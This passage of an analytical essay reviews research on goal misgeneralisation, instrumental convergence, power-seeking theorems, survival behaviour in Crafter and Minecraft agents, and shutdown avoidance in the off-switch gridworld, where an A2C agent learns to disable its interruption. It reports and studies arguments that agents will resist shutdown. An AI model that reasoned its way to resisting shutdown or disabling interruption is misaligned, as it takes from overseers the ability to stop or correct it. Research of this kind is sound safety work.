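Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can keep pursuing a means to a reward after it no longer leads to the reward. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to use them for something other than the reward. For example, they trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end.

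Their maze game with keys and chests is closer to food and water. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key, but picking up a key earns nothing. The researchers trained agents with PPO in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys, then tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. Half the keys were now useless, but the agents went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest. If collecting three surplus keys takes ten steps each, the delay lowers the discounted value of the last chest's reward by 26% at a discount factor of 0.99.

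During training, the agents never had more keys than they could use, so "collect every key" and "collect keys while there are chests to open" led to similar actions and earned similar rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a similar game. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that valued keys for their own sake would pick them up slightly too early but still open chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it would make long detours to collect keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn to pursue keys because keys are easier to get than opened chests.

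Staying alive in Crafter, like collecting scarce keys, is useful almost all the time, which is a reason to expect self-maintenance to continue after it stops being useful. The lava deaths are only weak evidence that it would stop under unfamiliar rules. Naderi and colleagues' agent apparently grew careless when it had little left to gain, but it had billions of steps in which to learn about such situations, whereas the agents in the maze first met surplus keys during the test.

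More varied training can prevent the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each training level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. A few training episodes in which thirst did no harm might similarly teach a Crafter agent when not to drink.

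It is unclear whether the agent valued keys as an end or collected them out of habit. Occasionally, an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen of keys it already had. This looks more like a habit of moving towards anything key-shaped, since an agent that valued having keys would gain nothing by reaching the pictures. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's objective from its behaviour alone, and say that their work does not show a network carrying out its own search for ways to reach a goal.

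They offer a formal way to separate goal-directed behaviour from a fixed routine. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule. In their test on a small grid, a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old position had a probability of over 99.9% of being goal-directed, while one that had memorised a single route, and got stuck when its starting point moved, had a probability of about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, so nobody can simply apply it to Crafter.

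Another of their results affects how to interpret the food and water tests in the previous section. In CoinRun, the value function's predictions were highest when the player was next to the wall at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place its value function rated highest. In a new situation, a policy can therefore lead an agent away from states that the value function trained with it rates highly. Under new rules, Naderi and colleagues' agent might not seek water even if its value function still rated water highly.

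### A reward that pays for the means

In the maze, the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong thing from it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state model to analyse the reverse case, in which the agent maximises its reward perfectly but the reward is given for a means as if it were an end.

| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
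|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move on, which succeeds with a small probability ε |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Stay, or move on to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | M, a large number | Return to the common state |

The aim is the highest average reward per step. The best policy always moves on, which gives

average reward = ε · (M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.19. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 at every step.

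Now suppose the designer gives the agent a proxy reward that mixes the true reward of each state with its value, meaning the reward that can be expected to follow from it:

proxy reward = (1 − β) · true reward + β · value

where β is the degree of mixing. In the example, the values of the three states are 0, 18.6 and 19.8, measured from the common state. The instrumental goal is worth almost as much as the terminal goal because it is only one step away. If β is 0.07, the proxy reward for being at the instrumental goal is 0.37. An agent that stays there gets 0.37 per step, while one that keeps moving on averages only 0.20, because it spends most of its time in the common state. The agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays, and gets the worst possible true reward. In this example, the switch happens once β exceeds about 0.06.

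The main theorem generalises this. An agent that maximises the proxy will get stuck at the instrumental goal, however small the degree of mixing, if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Marklund and colleagues attribute the problem to two properties of the environment: the states with high reward are hard to revisit, and some states with high value but low reward are easy to revisit or stay in.

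They also prove that such a mix-up can arise when a system learns its reward from human choices. If people prefer one short piece of behaviour to another because of what they expect to follow, a standard learning method can mistake that expectation for reward. In their example from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

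Crafter avoids this trap for drinking because it rewards only the first drink. If it gave +1 for every drink, a player that stood at a lake and drank at every step would earn a discounted return of about 98, at a discount factor of 0.99, before dying at around step 400. All 22 achievements together could add at most 22. The player would then drink for the reward rather than to survive, and would die as a result. Rewarding a means to an end can also help, as the small thirst penalty did in the hungry-thirsty experiment.

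Marklund and colleagues suggest that self-preservation could become an end in itself in a similar way, but their example doesn't quite show this. In the example, people want an agent to shut down, but a flawed reward function might reward it for each step towards shutdown. The agent could then stay on to keep getting rewards, but staying on would still be a means to those rewards.

### Survival games with altered rules

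In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) changed Crafter's rules to see how well agents adapt. Their game can alter the terrain, the rules of survival, and the materials and tools that each task requires. They trained a separate DreamerV3 agent for a million steps in each of seven altered worlds. They also took an agent trained in ordinary Crafter and tested it in the same worlds. The table shows average reward per episode over 20 trials.

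| World | Trained in that world | Trained in Crafter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| New terrain | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| New survival rules | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| New tasks | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| New terrain and survival rules | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| New terrain and tasks | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| New survival rules and tasks | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| All three | 5.1 | 1.2 |

The agent trained in Crafter did worse in every altered world. Skilled human players earned 16 to 18 after five practice episodes, so the worlds are playable.

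The world with new survival rules comes closest to testing whether self-maintenance persists. In that world, cows shoot arrows and are inedible. Zombies are harmless, and eating one restores food, water and health. Water still relieves thirst, but judging by the sign convention in the game's settings, each drink lowers health by one point. Some of the combined worlds also change the effects of terrain. In one, walking on sand restores health and walking on coal is fatal.

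The agent's reward fell from 11.5 to 6.4 when it moved to the world with new survival rules. The total reward doesn't show whether the agent kept drinking the harmful water, failed to find food now that it couldn't eat cows, or was unprepared for the arrows. An agent trained in that world scored 8.6, but the gap between the two agents is uncertain because the standard deviations across trials were above 4.

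Counting drinks in this world would not settle the matter either. If Mars keeps Crafter's other rates, a waking player that drinks enough loses a health point every 21 steps and recovers one every 26. A player that never drinks loses one every 16 steps once its water runs out, and recovers none. Drinking is still better unless zombies or ripe plants are available, so an agent that treated water purely as a means might drink it too. Going thirsty would be better only if each drink took away about three health points.

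Tang and colleagues also tested agents that use GPT-4 to choose their actions. In a world where drinking requires a sapling, one agent kept trying and failing to drink when its water was down to 1 out of 9. In the world with new survival rules and tasks, giving one agent the rules raised its score on Crafter's overall measure from 1.3% to 9.2%, so at least some of its failures came from not knowing the rules rather than from fixed habits.

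Two other studies changed what was in the world but not the effects of food and water. In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) gave cows, zombies, trees and other objects new colours. A PPO agent trained only on the original colours scored 10.5% with those and 7.3% with the new ones. An agent that doesn't recognise a cow may go hungry however much it values food, so this is mainly a test of perception.

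They also varied the number of objects. An easy world had about 100 cows and 3 zombies, while a hard one had 6 cows and 60 zombies. PPO agents trained in the easy world scored 14.6% there and 3.0% in the hard one. Stanić and colleagues did not train any agents in the hard world, so the drop could be due to its difficulty as much as a failure to adapt. They separately trained agents without the display of levels and belongings, and the score of the PPO agent without memory fell from 10.3% to 6.9%. Without the display, agents can't learn to drink in response to a low water reading, but we can't tell from the overall score whether they drank less.

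Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster, Stronger*, tested language-model agents in Crafter with no zombies, the normal number or twice the normal number. Their system, SpeedRunner, writes short programs for the agent to reuse and revises them after every ten episodes. As zombies became more common, a larger share of these programs contained words about creatures or combat. This is the closest any of the three studies comes to measuring self-defence separately, but it is a count of words in code, not of actions in the game. Huang and colleagues also tested the agents in the same conditions they had learned in, so the experiment doesn't show whether defences persist after the zombies are gone.

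None of the three studies reports how often an agent ate, drank or slept after moving to a world with new survival rules, or how long it lived. It is therefore still unknown whether learned self-maintenance in Crafter continues once it is no longer useful. Mars could provide much of what is needed to test this, because it already lets researchers change what water does. They would need to let a trained Crafter agent keep learning in a world where thirst was harmless, and count how often it drank.

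### The Minecraft agent that would not change course

The team that failed to teach its Minecraft agent to make an iron sword suggests that the agent contained a mesa-optimiser, a process inside the network that pursues its own goal. They think this goal was to keep imitating the behaviour the agent had learned in earlier training. They report trying many settings for the learning rate and for the penalty on departing from the old policy, but none stopped the agent from repeating its old behaviour or wandering at random.

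The random wandering counts against the team's explanation. If the agent had a strong goal of its own, it should have pursued that goal competently when the penalty was too weak to keep its policy from changing. The team doesn't say which settings led to which result, but a simpler explanation would account for both results. A strong penalty keeps the policy as it was, while a weak one can let the policy lose its old skills, and the agent won't learn better ones if it rarely comes across the new reward. The team acknowledges that the agent was unlikely to discover the necessary steps by chance.

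An agent with a goal of imitating its earlier behaviour is also hard to distinguish from one whose network has barely changed. The task makes this harder because a diamond pickaxe and an iron sword require many of the same materials. For much of the task, an agent still pursuing the pickaxe would act the same as one learning to make the sword.

The team's survival experiment suggests that earlier training had not permanently fixed the agent's behaviour. A similar starting policy learned to explore and avoid danger when rewarded for each new area, which an agent can find just by walking. Weak exploration and short training therefore explain the failure better than a hidden goal does. An agent that found a new way to reach such a goal would be stronger evidence for it. The team could put diamonds in a chest beside the player, offer no reward for a pickaxe, and see whether the agent took the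 diamonds and made a pickaxe anyway.

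## The instrumental convergence argument, premise by premise

The instrumental convergence argument is about many agents with many goals, and it makes particular claims about why they would protect themselves. Even if an experiment proved that a Crafter agent drinks to get later rewards and not out of habit, that would not be enough to make the game a small example of instrumental convergence.

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made the argument in 2008 in *The Basic AI Drives*. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes its opening example, a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off although nobody programmed it to. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues more briefly that a robot with the goal of playing good chess can't play once it is off, so it should try to stay on. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) makes the same point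 using expected utility, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A future in which someone has unplugged the robot contains no games, so its utility is very low, and a robot that maximises expected utility will act to prevent it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the example into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, even counting grains of sand, but that a few means, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, would serve nearly all of these goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares this to driving, where people have many destinations but almost everyone has to stop for fuel.

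Bostrom's argument applies only if the goal extends some way into the future and the agent could help achieve it by surviving. Survival may also matter less for software that can copy itself, since a copy with the same goal could continue the work.

The argument appeals partly because it doesn't require a survival instinct. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in 2019 that AI "never needed to evolve" and so has no such instinct. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) quotes them as an example of the view that worries about AI self-preservation come from treating machines like people. If the argument is right, the lack of an instinct makes little difference, because any goal that an agent can't pursue when dead can lead it to protect itself.

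### The premises and how they fare in Crafter

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. For most goals, and in most situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it survives.
2. Capable agents find out what makes their goals more likely, and act on it.
3. Therefore most capable agents will tend to preserve themselves.

In Crafter, survival helps for as long as any achievement is within reach, because a dead player can't unlock achievements.

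The step from "survival would help" to "the agent will pursue it" is bigger, and two philosophers have objected to it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help with many of his aims, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that agents have several goals at once. Money would serve many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law.

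Gallow's point about what an agent gives up to improve its chances of survival applies directly to Crafter. By the earlier calculation, the agent would be right to skip a drink that clearly improves its odds of survival if getting it takes a long detour. Thorstad's point about competing goals hardly applies, since the only other thing the game rewards is health, which also favours survival. Crafter is therefore an unusually easy case for the argument. An agent with more varied goals might have some that conflict with staying alive.

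The premise about capable agents is harder to apply. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he expects a more intelligent agent to be more likely to recognise what would serve its goals. Omohundro's robot has to work out that being unplugged would be bad for its chess, perhaps without ever having been unplugged. A Crafter agent never has to infer that death is bad, because it learns from its own deaths, each of which can lower the value function's predictions for the states that led to it. Naderi and colleagues trained their agent for 100 billion steps, during which its players died between 50 and 100 million times, judging by how long they lived at each stage.

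DreamerV3 comes a little closer to Bostrom's picture because it trains on imagined experience, but it too has to learn about death from actual deaths in the game. The premise can also fail outright. The Minecraft agent rewarded only for items would have gathered more of them by eating and sheltering, but it learned to do neither.

### A theorem about most reward functions

Turner and colleagues give "most goals" an exact meaning. They describe a world by its states, the actions available in each state, and where each action leads, but leave the reward unspecified. A goal is then a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. They ask how many of these functions make a given action the best one.

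Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a terminal state, in which every action leads back to the same state. The agent can also remain for ever in some other states, though it can leave them. All of these are lasting states, meaning states in which the agent can stay indefinitely. Turner and colleagues then consider an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an endless run, which is what maximising the ordinary return amounts to as the discount factor approaches 1. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, not on the rewards it collects on the way.

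The proof works by swapping rewards between states. If a reward function makes shutdown the best place to end up, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another lasting state the agent can reach makes that state the best instead. Every reward function that makes shutdown best therefore has a counterpart that doesn't, so shutdown can be the best outcome for at most half of the ways of rearranging the rewards, ties aside. Each additional lasting state the agent can reach provides another counterpart and lowers that share. Since the agent can't leave a terminal state, it must never enter one if it would do better elsewhere.

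Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the maze and ghosts but dropping the usual score. In their example, moving left hits a ghost and ends the game, while other moves leave thousands of possible end states. Moving left is the wrong choice under most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble Pac-Man's score.

### A case with five states

Suppose an agent can end up in any of five lasting states, one of which is shutdown, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. If the discount factor is close to 1, the agent does best by going to the state with the highest reward and staying there. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the chance that shutdown is best is one in five.

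The discount factor matters because a short-sighted agent cares about the journey. Let shutdown be one step away and put the other four states behind a corridor, which takes one step to cross and has a random reward of its own. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, then

share of draws in which shutdown is best = 0.5 − 0.3γ

At γ = 0 the agent compares only the next two rewards and chooses shutdown half the time. That share falls to 35% at γ = 0.5 and 20.3% at γ = 0.99.

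Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as roughly the reward per step it could obtain from there, averaged across all the reward functions it might have. In the five-state case, power is 1/2 in the shutdown state, because the agent can only get the reward that state gives. An agent that can choose among the other four states has a power of 4/5, the average value of the highest of four randomly drawn rewards. Staying alive "seeks power" in this sense, which doesn't involve controlling anyone.

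These figures assume that the agent knows how to reach every state. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues consider an agent that has to learn this by trial and error. The two best-hidden end states in its world can each be reached by only one action among an astronomical number, so in practice the agent will never find them and has less power as a result. The same limit applies in the five-state case, where an agent that had found only one of the four alternatives to shutdown would prefer shutdown in half of all draws. A similar lack of experience may be part of what went wrong for the item-collecting agent in Minecraft, which had hardly ever experienced the long survival that eating would have made possible.

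### What death pays

In the theorem, the shutdown state has a reward drawn like any other state's, and the agent receives it at every step forever. In Crafter, death gives no reward. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) uses a third rule, under which shutdown gives its reward once. The table shows that the choice of rule has a large effect in the five-state case, with a discount factor of 0.99, no corridor and all states one step away.

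| What shutdown pays | Rewards in the other four states | Shutdown is best in |
|---|---|---|
| A random reward at every step | Random, from the same range | 1 draw in 5 |
| A random reward, once | Between 0 and 1 | 1 draw in 500 million |
| Nothing | Between 0 and 1 | No draws |
| Nothing | Between −1 and 1 | 1 draw in 16 |

When shutdown gives a reward only once, the agent can stay in any other state and collect about 100 times that state's reward. Shutdown is then best only if its reward is more than 100 times that of each of the four alternatives. When shutdown gives no reward, it is best only if the rewards of all four alternatives are negative.

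Crafter belongs in the third row, leaving aside its small penalties for lost health. Hafner wrote a reward that a player can earn only while alive, so we can show that survival is useful without counting over possible rewards. An agent that survives in Crafter therefore confirms only that survival is useful under one reward function, while the theorem is about how many others would give the same result.

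### Objections to counting goals

The theorem treats every rearrangement of the rewards as equally important, and Thorstad attacks this with an example he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 20 states and there are four others, the best state is in Dreamland in 20 of every 24 rearrangements. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would choose to go there and stay.

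Thorstad argues that either answer is awkward. If agents would go to Dreamland, their avoidance of shutdown is easy to fix. If a sensible agent would instead see that the 20 states are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, including whether they will avoid shutdown.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces another valid reward function, but it doesn't follow that he might easily have grown up with it.

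Turner and colleagues concede part of this. They write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some rearrangements are likelier than others. Their theorem is best read as a starting assumption for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goal, and the count matters less as that person learns more about the goal. We know Crafter's reward exactly, so Dreamland doesn't apply there. Even if death led to 20 different end screens, none of them would give any reward. The incentive to survive is more secure in Crafter than in the theorem, but only because a person set the rewards.

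Gallow similarly imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are randomly sampled from all possible desires. If Sia makes a single choice between any two acts, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. Gallow concludes that we should consider her no more likely than not to choose to promote her own survival.

This differs from the one-in-five result because the two treat survival differently. If staying on were a single outcome with a single reward, shutdown would be best in half of all draws, as Gallow finds. The share falls to a fifth only because staying on leads to a further choice among four states. Gallow finds the same effect in an example where Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's. She will probably wait, because one prize is unlikely to be better than all the later ones. He accepts that random desires bias Sia towards choices that leave more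 choices for later.

Gallow denies that this is a bias towards survival, because the option that leads to more choices can also be the one that might kill her. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. With at most four rounds, she can plan to play zero, one, two, three or four. Four of these five plans begin with pulling the trigger. If each plan is equally likely, as Gallow assumes, she will play at least once 80% of the time and die about 28% of the time.

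A similar conflict arises in Crafter when a player approaches lava to look for diamonds. Staying on the grass is safer, but the remaining achievements are in the mountains. If survival is only a means, a good agent should take that risk, and we shouldn't expect it to live as long as possible. The long-lived agents that Park and colleagues trained with a penalty of 10 for dying are therefore weaker evidence for the convergence argument than shorter-lived agents trained without one.

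Clark replies to Gallow by reasoning from the goal itself instead of sampling goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, being shut down before then makes success less likely, however unusual the goal is. This gives an agent some incentive to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't show how strong the incentive is, and Clark accepts that this isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. Gallow gives the example of delivering a quart of milk as soon as possible, which requires Sia to survive only briefly. Stopping to make herself safer would only delay her.

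We can work out the size in Crafter, as in the earlier example of the second drink. This is an advantage of studying the question in a game, since nobody can do the same calculation for a hypothetical superintelligence.

### From the best policy to a trained one

The theorem describes optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. A Crafter agent sees only part of its world and plays far from perfectly. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to such agents, but they don't prove it.

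Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the result to many other ways of making decisions, including some that are far from optimal. The main requirement is that the process is retargetable, meaning that changing its goal changes what it does. Training usually has this property because a different reward tends to produce a different policy, although the Minecraft team found an exception with the iron sword.

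Krakovna and Kramar ask what an agent would do in a situation it never met in training. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented by a reward function that fits everything the agent did in training. Many functions will fit. In CoinRun, for example, both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit the agent's behavior in training.

The agent then arrives in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it has never visited. Training doesn't constrain the rewards there, so the same swap works again. If a reward function fits the training data and makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep returning to gives a function that fits the data just as well but makes staying on better. With n such states and a high enough discount factor, at least n/(n + 1) of the fitting functions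 lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least four in five when n is 4.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that rewards can't be negative, that the agent can't reach any familiar state from the new one, and that every reward function that fits the agent's training is equally likely to be the one it learned. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the last assumption. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will also know not to steal an unattended albino snake, because the lesson was about theft, not particular snakes. He argues that modern AI systems generalise in the same way, so they still apply what they learned in training when they face a new situation.

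The objection is a good one for large language models but less convincing for the small networks that play these games. Agents trained by Langosco and colleagues learned to collect keys they couldn't use. Crafter agents are very simple systems, and Thorstad himself points out that many examples of this kind depend on such systems.

The result is also hard to apply to Crafter because the agent has already met ordinary deaths thousands or millions of times, so any reward function that fits its training must account for them. A new kind of death, such as from the fatal coal in one of the altered worlds that Tang and colleagues built, would be outside its training. But Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent picks the best action for its goal, which requires it to know which action shuts it down. An agent trained in ordinary Crafter doesn't know that the coal is deadly, so it can't avoid that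 danger, whatever its goal.

### Criteria for resemblance

Bostrom's wording suggests four criteria to look for in a trained agent. Three come from his description of a value that is instrumental, holds for a wide range of goals, and holds in a wide range of situations. The fourth follows from the meaning of "instrumental", since a means loses its value when it no longer serves an end.

| Criterion | What would count against it | Evidence from survival games |
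|---|---|---|
| The reward doesn't pay for survival itself | Agents stop looking after themselves when the direct payment goes | Mixed: most drinks earn nothing, but health does |
| It appears under many different rewards | Only a few rewards produce it | Thin: few rewards tried, with at least one clear failure |
| It extends to unfamiliar threats | Agents avoid only what killed them in training | Almost none: scores fell in altered worlds, but nobody reported causes of death |
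| It lapses when survival is useless | Agents stay careful with nothing left to gain | Suggestive: the lava deaths, some of which were probably accidents |

Some criteria are harder to meet than others. Researchers can make sure the first is met in advance by how they set up the reward. In the original Crafter, they would have to remove the health term, which in effect rewards survival. Craftax-Classic is slightly closer to meeting this criterion because it has no lava penalty.

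The criterion about unfamiliar threats would be too strict if it required an agent to avoid dangers it can't detect. People die of carbon monoxide because they can't smell it, not because they don't want to live. A fair test would give the agent a sign it already understands, such as falling health. Researchers could add a plant that takes one health point at every touch. An agent that had learned only to keep away from zombies and lava would keep touching the plant, while one that responded to falling health in general would back off.

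An agent could also fail the last criterion without being any safer. Bostrom notes that people seem to value their survival partly for its own sake. A trained agent that did the same would keep protecting itself even when survival no longer served its other goals. The convergence argument would not explain this kind of self-preservation, which might be more persistent than the instrumental kind.

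### The strongest case that survival games are a small instance

Crafter's designer gave the agents no instruction to stay alive, and most self-maintenance earns no immediate reward. Yet trained agents kept drinking, sealed themselves into caves at night, and valued water most when the player was thirsty and hurt. This is what one would expect if survival had become a means of earning the remaining rewards.

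The pattern also appears without Crafter's rewards. For example, the curious agents of Burda and colleagues avoided dying in Atari games. None of these agents has the evolutionary history that LeCun and Zador thought a survival instinct required.

The argument is that capable agents will find what helps them achieve their goals. Trial and error is one way to find it, so it isn't a serious objection that these agents learned from deaths instead of reasoning about them. Present-day AI systems also get much of their behaviour from training. If useful means can become part of a policy without anyone intending it, that matters whether or not the system can explain why it uses them.

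The link between death and lost reward also exists outside games, though the usual objection is that Hafner built it into Crafter. A chess robot can't win while it is unplugged, and a delivery robot with a flat battery can't deliver anything. Nobody has to write a rule for this, because in almost any task an agent that stops working stops getting reward. On this view, ending the episode at death makes Crafter more realistic, since a game in which dead players kept scoring would be artificial.

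### The strongest case that they only reflect design

Reinforcement learning teaches agents to do whatever leads to reward. In Crafter, survival leads to reward, so agents learn to survive, just as they learn to collect saplings. If every step carried a small penalty, the same algorithm could teach them to die at once. The convergence argument also claims that survival helps with most goals and that an agent can foresee this, but nobody has shown either in Crafter.

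Besides ending the episode at death, Hafner also made neglect kill quickly and added rewards for health and for the first drink, meal and sleep, all of which push the agent towards looking after itself. Without such help, the item-collecting agent in Minecraft neglected itself until it died.

Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of situations, but researchers who want to study survival pick games in which it is difficult. In many earlier environments, a player could survive by doing nothing, so an agent had nothing to learn about staying alive, whatever its goal. Agents that learn to survive in a game designed to be deadly therefore can't show how common the pressure toward self-preservation is elsewhere.

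The comparison with real tasks also has limits. A stopped agent does no work, but another copy might finish the task, as Bostrom allows, or the task might take only five minutes and be over before any danger arises. A Crafter player works alone, and its achievements take hundreds of steps. The comparison holds for long tasks that depend on one particular agent, and it weakens as tasks become shorter or easier to hand over.

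Both readings fit what agents do in the ordinary game, but they predict different results from an experiment that would bring Crafter closer to the theorem. Researchers could give each of the 22 achievements a random value between −1 and +1, remove the health reward, and train a new agent on each of a hundred such sets of values. The chance that all 22 values in a set are negative is about one in four million, so practically every agent would start with at least one achievement that gave it a reason to stay alive.

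In about half of the draws, the first drink would carry a penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 and the expected reward from surviving the rest of the episode is 1.41. If drinking raises the chance of survival by 30 percentage points, its net value is −0.08, and the agent should put it off. If the agent is close to death and drinking raises the chance by 90 points, its net value is +0.77. An agent that waited until it was dangerously thirsty and then drank despite the penalty would be drinking for the sake of later reward. If instead agents learned to drink only in the draws that rewarded it, the design reading would explain Crafter better.

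## Dying in a game compared with being shut down

Even if agents with random achievement values learned to drink despite a penalty, they would only have learned to keep a character alive, whereas Omohundro's chess robot resists a person switching it off. A mathematical model can treat death and shutdown as the same event. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that the death state in Martin and colleagues' model fits the paper's definition of a shutdown state, because the agent can never leave it. In practice, the two differ in ways that limit what we can learn from a survival game.

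| | Death in Crafter | Shutdown of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What ends | One character's run | The system's operation, perhaps for good |
| What causes it | Hunger, thirst, monsters, lava | People with authority over the system |
| Has the agent met it in training? | Thousands or millions of times | Usually not, except as a subject in text |
| Does avoiding it go against anyone's wishes? | No | Yes, if the people in charge want the system off |

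The last row matters most for safety. Hafner wants Crafter players to survive, so an agent that gets better at surviving, for example by sealing its cave against zombies, is doing what its designer intended. Shutdown avoidance is worrying because it sets a system against people who may have a good reason to stop it.

### What a Crafter agent preserves

The agent continues after its player dies. The same network starts the next episode in a new world, and training uses the death to improve the network. Naderi and colleagues' network continued through tens of millions of its players' deaths. If the "self" is the network, avoiding lava didn't preserve it, because lava couldn't harm the network.

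The agent learns to protect the reward left in the current episode. Suppose a player can unlock ten achievements in 300 steps and five more in the next 700. If it dies at step 300 every time, the network collects about 33,000 achievements in a million steps of training. If it lives to step 1,000, the network collects only 15,000. An agent that maximised its network's total reward over training would therefore die early in each episode. The algorithm counts reward only up to the end of each episode, so it favours the longer life.

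A researcher would shut down a Crafter agent by stopping the program or deleting the network. Nothing on the game's screen represents this, and none of the 17 actions affects it, so no policy can earn more reward by preventing it. Training in Crafter can teach an agent to stay alive in the game, but it can't directly teach it to avoid shutdown.

### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test in which the agent can affect whether someone stops it. The agent gets +50 for reaching a goal across a warehouse and loses 1 per step. The route passes through a corridor with an interruption tile, which in half of the episodes holds the agent in place until the episode ends at step 100. A button elsewhere in the grid disables the tile, but reaching it takes extra steps.

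The direct route takes 8 steps and the route past the button takes 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). The average rewards are therefore

direct route = 0.5 × (50 − 8) + 0.5 × (−100) = −29

button route = 50 − 12 = 38

On average, pressing the button earns the agent 67 more points of reward than taking the direct route. Leike and colleagues want the agent to leave the button alone, so they judge safety by a separate score that the agent never sees and that counts only uninterrupted episodes. The direct route scores 42 on this measure, and the button route scores 38. Part of the incentive to press the button comes from the penalties the agent collects while it is held on the tile. But if an interruption ended the episode after five steps, the direct route would average 18.5 points of reward, and pressing the button would still earn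 more.

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. A2C, which like PPO learns from the results of its current policy, learned to press the button, while Rainbow walked straight to the goal.

The difference comes from how each algorithm learns from an interruption. When the tile holds the agent, the mechanism replaces its chosen move, "left", with "up", which gets it nowhere. Rainbow records the failure under "up". It records "left" only when the agent moved left, and those episodes led to the goal. Interruptions therefore don't lower Rainbow's estimate of the corridor's value, and pressing the button only adds four steps. A2C learns from the reward that follows its decisions, and that reward is far lower when the tile holds the agent.

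Orseau and Armstrong predicted this difference in 2016, but it depends on which move the agent records when it is interrupted. Leike and colleagues had to modify Rainbow to record the move that the interruption mechanism carried out rather than the move Rainbow chose. If Rainbow had recorded its choice, "left", its data would have shown that move failing half the time, which would have given it an incentive to press the button.

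In another task from the same collection, a robot has to reach a goal on an island, and the episode ends if it enters the water. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, though each stepped into the water more than 100 times during training. So Rainbow learned to avoid a fatal hazard but not an off switch. No mechanism replaced its move when it entered the water, so its records linked the death to the move that caused it. Rainbow's agents in Crafter could learn from lava and thirst in the same way. Learning to avoid death is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm will learn to avoid interruption.

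A safe result can also come from a misunderstanding. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of the grid with 50-step episodes and no explanation of the tiles or the reward. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on the hidden safety measure, close to the score of 42 for walking directly to the goal without error. In its written reasoning, the model mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect. When the tile stopped it, the model concluded that it had picked the object up.

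### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

Some researchers have tried to remove the incentive through the reward. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proposed a reward called DReST, which trains an agent to have no preference between shorter and longer runs while still doing good work in each. The agent plays a series of identical grids, each with coins to collect and a button that delays shutdown. In run number i, the reward is

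reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · (coins collected / most coins possible in a run of that length)

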